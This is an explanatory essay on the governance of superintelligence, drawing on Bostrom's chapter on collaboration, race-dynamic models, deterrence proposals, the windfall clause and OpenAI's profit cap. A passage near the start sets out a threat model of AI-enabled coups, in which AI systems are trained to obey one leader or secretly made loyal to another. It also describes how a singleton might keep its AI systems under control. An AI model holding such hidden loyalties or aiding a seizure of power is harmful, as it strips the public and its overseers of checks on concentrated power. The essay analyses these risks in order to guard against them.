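The economist Bryan Caplan sees world government as a danger in itself. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), he asked why past totalitarian regimes had softened or collapsed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman report two of his explanations in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). Soviet party members lost faith when they saw that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and when leaders died, their successors changed course. Under a world government there would be no freer countries to compare with, and AI systems would not have to die. It is uncertain how much succession matters, however, because Finnveden and colleagues also mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

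Most dictators evidently fall for other reasons, and AI could remove some of those too. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone who wants to seize power has so far needed the help of many people, any of whom could refuse. AI systems that replaced soldiers and officials would not refuse if their makers had trained them to obey the head of government, or had secretly made them loyal to someone else. A small group with exclusive access to the best systems could also use them to plan a coup. This danger would remain even if the control problem were solved, and solving it could make the danger worse.

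Institutions would also have very little time to react. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this with a thought experiment in which the past century's events happen ten times as fast and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. The paper recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, so that no one group can easily control them all.

In the Palladium essay *God Hates Singletons*, Wolf Tivy, the magazine's editor-at-large, argues that no singleton could remain stable. Tivy says a value system becomes outdated as it changes the world, and that liberty, for example, had a clearer meaning in the eighteenth century than it has now. A ruler also needs specialised agencies, which develop interests of their own even if they agree on ultimate values. Without an outside enemy to unite them, they would turn on one another. Tivy adds that researchers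 have failed to design an agent that could provably keep its values, and suspects that results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems make this impossible.

Finnveden and colleagues had proposed ways around much of this. Digital error correction can preserve a record of an institution's values almost perfectly. When a new dilemma came up, the institution could start several fresh copies of a mind that held the original values, brief each one differently and let them debate the answer. It could regularly reset AI systems that did routine work, and have other systems supervise those that needed long experience. If it already dominated the world, its loyal systems could far outnumber any opponents, so a dissenting faction would have little chance of building a rival power.

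These measures do not require an agent that can prove its own stability, so the limits on formal proof are less damaging than Tivy suggests. Agencies with conflicting interests are a harder problem. An agency that needs years of accumulated knowledge cannot reset its staff every evening, and its supervisors may not understand its work well enough to notice that its aims have changed. Finnveden and colleagues cannot rule out every source of drift, but they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift if it wanted to. They are most confident about a civilisation willing to stagnate. It could stop technological progress and forbid some kinds of philosophical inquiry, and might then last millions of years.

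So the easiest singleton to keep stable could be among the worst to live under. Stability can also protect liberty, for instance if an institution guarantees free elections forever and leaves everything else open to change. Even if Tivy's argument is correct, a tyranny that collapsed after three centuries would still have ruled many generations. Tivy expects AI to cause human extinction anyway if it reaches human-level generality.

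### Can deterrence keep several powers in being?

If both a singleton and open war are too dangerous, the powers might try to hold one another in check. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A state has reason to fear a rival's bid for superintelligence whether the rival keeps control of the system or loses it. It can therefore threaten to sabotage the project, first through espionage and covert tampering, then through open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. If every state expects this response, none should try for a monopoly.

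The authors think this already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. Building them underground could take three to five times as long. To avoid accidents, they want states to make clear what would provoke each kind of attack, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a facility that only runs consumer services.

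Deterrence of this kind requires the rival to notice a dangerous project and disable it before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a case in which AI researchers speed up progress tenfold, fitting a decade of AI development into a year. That might give spies and saboteurs enough time. At a thousand times the normal speed, the decade would take less than four days, and at a million times, about five minutes. A second breakthrough of Bostrom's kind might also run on computers already installed for other purposes, so satellites would have no new data centre to detect. Backups in several places would make sabotage even less effective.

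The proposal is therefore much more convincing before superintelligence than after it. It is meant mainly to postpone superintelligence, not to sustain a standoff for decades. To survive a second breakthrough, it would need monitoring and sabotage that kept up with much faster research. The powers would have to let machines decide when to attack and accept the risk of false alarms. The proposal also mentions a joint off-switch. If that switch worked against every power and none could disable it, it would do much of what Bostrom's enforcement agency does, and the powers would have to agree on who could use it before research became that fast.

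## Collaboration before superintelligence and the common good principle

If rival powers put off an agreement until after the transition, machines may do most of the bargaining. Bostrom therefore also asks what people could agree on beforehand (ch. 14, pp. 246–254). He wants an early agreement mainly because a race to build superintelligence would make its builders careless.

### The race dynamic

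In a race dynamic, a project trades safety for speed because it fears being overtaken by a rival, even if that rival does not exist. For example, the Allies hurried to build the atomic bomb because they wrongly believed that Germany might be close to having one (p. 246).

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published the year before the book, models such a race. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. With probability *s*, the AI works as intended and the winner gets 1. Otherwise, a disaster leaves everyone with 0. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

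Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *D*. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − *D* to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The laggard will overtake if *s* − *D* is more than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore *D*/*e*, capped at 1.

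With a lead of 0.3 and total enmity, the leader's safety level is 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.6. If the teams are tied, the safety level falls to zero and disaster is certain.

That last result looks odd because, as *Superintelligence 28*, the instalment of Grace's reading group on this part of the book, notes, a team that spends nothing on safety is racing to take over a world worth nothing. It would often do better to accept a smaller chance of winning a more valuable world. The model doesn't allow that trade because the team with the higher score always wins, so a team that takes any precautions is certain to lose to an equally capable team that takes none.

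In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) drop this assumption and let luck affect who wins. They use *m*, or "decisiveness", to measure how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. For two equally capable and totally hostile states, their formulas give a safety level of 2/*m*, again capped at 1. Both states take full precautions if *m* is 2 and a third of full precautions if *m* is 6. Safety falls towards zero, as in the original model, only when the tiniest lead settles the race.

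### More rivals and more information

Bostrom draws two more lessons from the model. Extra teams make a race more dangerous, since each has less chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks, and so does extra information about who is ahead (p. 248). The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when enmity is total and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2:

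| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

The book states both rules without qualification, but the earlier paper had found exceptions to each. When teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a large field. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, the chance of disaster is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Openness can also reduce the risk. When capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5 and enmity is 0.5, two teams that know each other's capabilities as well as their own face a 67% chance of disaster, compared with 78% if each knows only its own. The chance is lowest, at 50%, when neither team knows even its own capability.

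The case against openness is weaker when luck affects who wins. Rivals who learn each other's strength compete less if they find they are far apart, but both cut corners if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In one of their examples, the change comes at *m* = 6.

They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the United States, already convinced it was far behind, rapidly built up its own force. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik illustrates the opposite danger, because its launch showed the United States that it was narrowly behind and set off the space race. These examples make the mechanism more plausible but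 don't test it. The missile race was also largely about numbers, whereas the model is about who first develops a new technology.

Bostrom later became more selective about what information AI developers should share. He favoured openness about safety methods and goals, but thought that openness about source code, and possibly about capability, could make an AI race more competitive.

### The case for sharing the gains

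Collaboration would reduce haste and leave more time for safety. It would also make it easier to share ideas about the control problem, which hostile rivals tend to keep to themselves. Collaboration between states could also prevent a war. A country losing a winner-takes-all race might attack its rival's project in desperation, and the leading country, expecting this, might attack first (p. 249).

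Bostrom also expects broad collaborations to spread the gains more widely. Each sponsor will want at least its fair share, and more outsiders will have a friend or relative in the project. Members of a larger group also have to give up less to be generous to outsiders. If 90% of people already belong to the project, bringing everyone else up to the same level takes no more than 10% of what the members have (pp. 249–250).

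Bostrom argues that, in fairness, everyone should at least get part of the benefit of superintelligence, because whoever builds it puts everyone on the planet at risk, including people who never agreed to it.

The argument from self-interest depends on how much there is to share. If the observable universe is as uninhabited as it looks, it contains more than one galaxy for every living person. Most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies (p. 250). Both offers yield one galaxy on average, but someone who already has a galaxy gains very little from a second.

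Bostrom sees several limits to this. No amount of wealth will satisfy two people who each want to be the richest person alive. A utilitarian may think a billion galaxies full of happy lives a billion times better than one, and would gamble if the odds were even slightly favourable. Ordinary selfish people might also become harder to satisfy, because a digital billionaire could buy a thousand times more computing power than a digital millionaire, and perhaps a thousand times more life. A billionaire today does not live a thousand times longer than a millionaire.

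Even then, Bostrom expects most people to choose 2,000 extra years of life for certain over a one-in-ten chance of 30,000, although the gamble offers 3,000 years on average (p. 251). Physics also limits how much computing a single continuous life can use.

However, Bostrom's galaxy example describes the position of an ordinary citizen. The owners of a leading project might have a one-in-three chance of winning, and they would prefer a guaranteed equal share only if they cared very little about anything beyond the first galaxy. These owners, whose agreement matters most, therefore have the weakest selfish reason to share. They would still have reason to do so if it lowered enmity, because in the race model a leader can take more precautions when its rival has less to fear from losing.

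### How earlier collaboration affects later collaboration

Bostrom thinks that if the takeoff is slow, powers that work together before the transition could plausibly continue to do so afterwards, because their relationships may last and they have time to steer events.

A fast takeoff could reverse the effect, so that more collaboration beforehand made a multipolar outcome more likely (p. 252). Without much collaboration, one project would probably go through the transition alone, gain a decisive strategic advantage and form a singleton. With somewhat more collaboration, several projects could time their progress so that none got ahead, or a group of countries could build a superintelligence together while refusing to let it become a world government.

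The paradox depends partly on Bostrom's choice of words, since he counts any singleton as a highly collaborative order, even a dictatorship that few of its subjects would call collaborative. In practice, though, partners who prevent a singleton may leave the world open to later wars, technology races and Malthusian competition. Bostrom answers that they would keep their independence only if they foresaw no catastrophe from it. This expects a lot of governments, which might keep their independence simply because none wanted to give it up.

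### Joint projects

Collaboration could be as modest as two AI teams pooling their work or two companies buying shares in each other. States could also build a superintelligence together. They have shared large scientific projects before, including the particle physics laboratory CERN and the International Space Station, but this one would need far more secrecy. Bostrom suggests that its scientists might have to live in isolation and communicate with the outside world through a single vetted channel (p. 253). Broad sponsorship would not require a large staff. In principle, the United Nations General Assembly could sponsor a project with one scientist on behalf of all humanity.

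Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, pointed out in *Superintelligence 28* that a secret international project makes much less sense if AI is developed slowly and incrementally. He also thought the race model was too simple because it treats safety as a disadvantage, when customers might prefer careful companies and an AI that works closely with people may need to be safe to be useful. One participant replied that policy should concentrate on the cases where such incentives don't help. That is a good reason to plan for a race, but it doesn't address Brundage's point about secrecy, which concerns how fast the technology develops.

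A software developer in the group doubted that an international team could write good software, and expected the project to run late and over budget. The developer proposed a small core team in one place, with outside teams studying its work for flaws. This would keep much of the benefit of outside scrutiny, but each outside team would also learn how to build the system.

A less ambitious bargain might hold without an enforcer. *The IAEA Solution*, which models competition over risky technology, finds that rivals can sometimes reduce the risk by agreeing that the laggard will give up one kind of technology and the leader will share other discoveries in return.

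Bostrom wants collaboration to start early because nobody yet knows which project will reach superintelligence first. A project that might come last has much more reason to agree to share than one that is about to come first. But governments are unlikely to sign a worldwide agreement before they take superintelligence seriously, and collaboration could also speed up the technology before anyone has made it safe.

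### The common good principle and the windfall clause

Bostrom proposes starting with a moral norm that needs no treaty and would not speed up research. This norm, the common good principle, is that people should develop superintelligence only if it benefits all of humanity and serves widely shared moral ideals (p. 254). Individuals and organisations could adopt it voluntarily at first, and governments could later write it into law.

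Companies could put the principle into practice with a windfall clause, a promise to share all profits above a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year, with all of humanity. If a firm made $2 trillion, it would give away $1 trillion, or about $125 for each of eight billion people. If it made $100 trillion, each person would get more than $12,000. Bostrom argues that making the promise costs a firm almost nothing, because managers and investors give little weight to such an unlikely success. States could make a similar promise about any national output above, say, 90% of the world's total.

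The principle spread quickly. The Asilomar AI Principles, from a 2017 Future of Life Institute conference, end with a version of it and add that superintelligence should not benefit only one state or organisation. *The Windfall Clause*, a 2020 paper by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, worked out the second idea in detail. It suggested 1% of gross world product, now a little over a trillion dollars, as a rough threshold for windfall profits, and limited a firm's obligation to half of its additional profits. At that limit, a project that earns 20% a year keeps 15% after a 25% corporate tax, and 7.5% after the firm gives away half of the rest. The promise can therefore discourage investment once success is near, even though it costs nothing while success is remote.

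OpenAI tried something similar when it created a for-profit arm in 2019. It limited its first investors' returns to a hundred times their investment, with anything beyond that going to the non-profit that controlled the company. It removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025, giving the non-profit about a quarter of the shares and a conditional right to more. Earlier that year its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that a cap made sense when one project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong AI companies. The non-profit may do better under the new arrangement if OpenAI is very successful, but if the company succeeds on the scale Bostrom had in mind, humanity could lose most of what the cap would have secured.

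A participant in *Superintelligence 28* had predicted this kind of trouble, writing that everyone would support the common good principle beforehand, but whoever gained an advantage would be unlikely to share it, least of all with enemies. The participant thought the only hope was to tie the parties together so closely and so early that none could cheat. Bostrom partly agrees. He says the principle would eventually need specific requirements that others could verify, and that fine words alone will not make a dangerous technology safe (pp. 254, 259). OpenAI's cap was specific, but it lasted only until the company and its investors wanted to change it. A windfall clause would need an enforcer outside the firm.

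### Companies that anyone can own

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a form of collaboration that relies on ordinary property law. One or more companies would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) under government rules, and people and governments worldwide could buy shares. Even rival powers could invest, perhaps up to 20% each. The host government could block dangerous products but would promise not to seize the companies, which could put some of their data centres abroad to make seizure harder.

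The proposal extends the book's suggestion that competitors should invest in each other. A foreign government that owned part of the leading company would lose less if that company won, which means lower enmity in the race model. The host government could also lengthen the company's lead by merging competitors into it or holding them back. That would leave more time for safety but concentrate more power, and the paper does not recommend either one company or several.

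Bostrom prefers this to a national project modelled on the Manhattan Project. If the United States nationalised AGI, about 96% of the world's people would have no stake in it. He compares the two options using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. Ownership of the world's shares scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, and an American project owned equally by all Americans scores about 0.96. The first figure is somewhat too low for the leading AI laboratories, because founders and early investors own far more of them than of the stock market as a whole. The figure for the national project is also too low, since it assumes that every American would have an equal say.

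An international project like CERN would be fairer than a national one, but Bostrom thinks it would be slow to set up, expensive for governments and hard to protect from spies. He admits that open investment would not persuade America's rivals to stop their own projects today, and hopes only that it would make them race a little less hard.

Critics objected that the plan would enrich the founders and early investors whose work had increased the danger. Bostrom answered that governments could tax extreme gains but should not retroactively confiscate what people had earned under the existing rules. Others doubted that foreigners could trust an American promise not to seize the company. Bostrom pointed out that investors still lend to the American government at moderate rates. That shows they expect repayment, but it is weaker evidence about whether the government would seize a company that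 could decide a war.

A harder objection is that the plan offers little to anyone who thinks the world should stop building AGI until it is safe. Bostrom accepts this and says he thinks people are more likely to align AI with human aims than to shut it down. His plan lets the companies and their host government decide how fast to develop AGI.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September by calling for slower progress, and in November he proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). By early December, these calls had made slowing down a mainstream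 proposal within the industry, but Congress had not passed a law requiring it.
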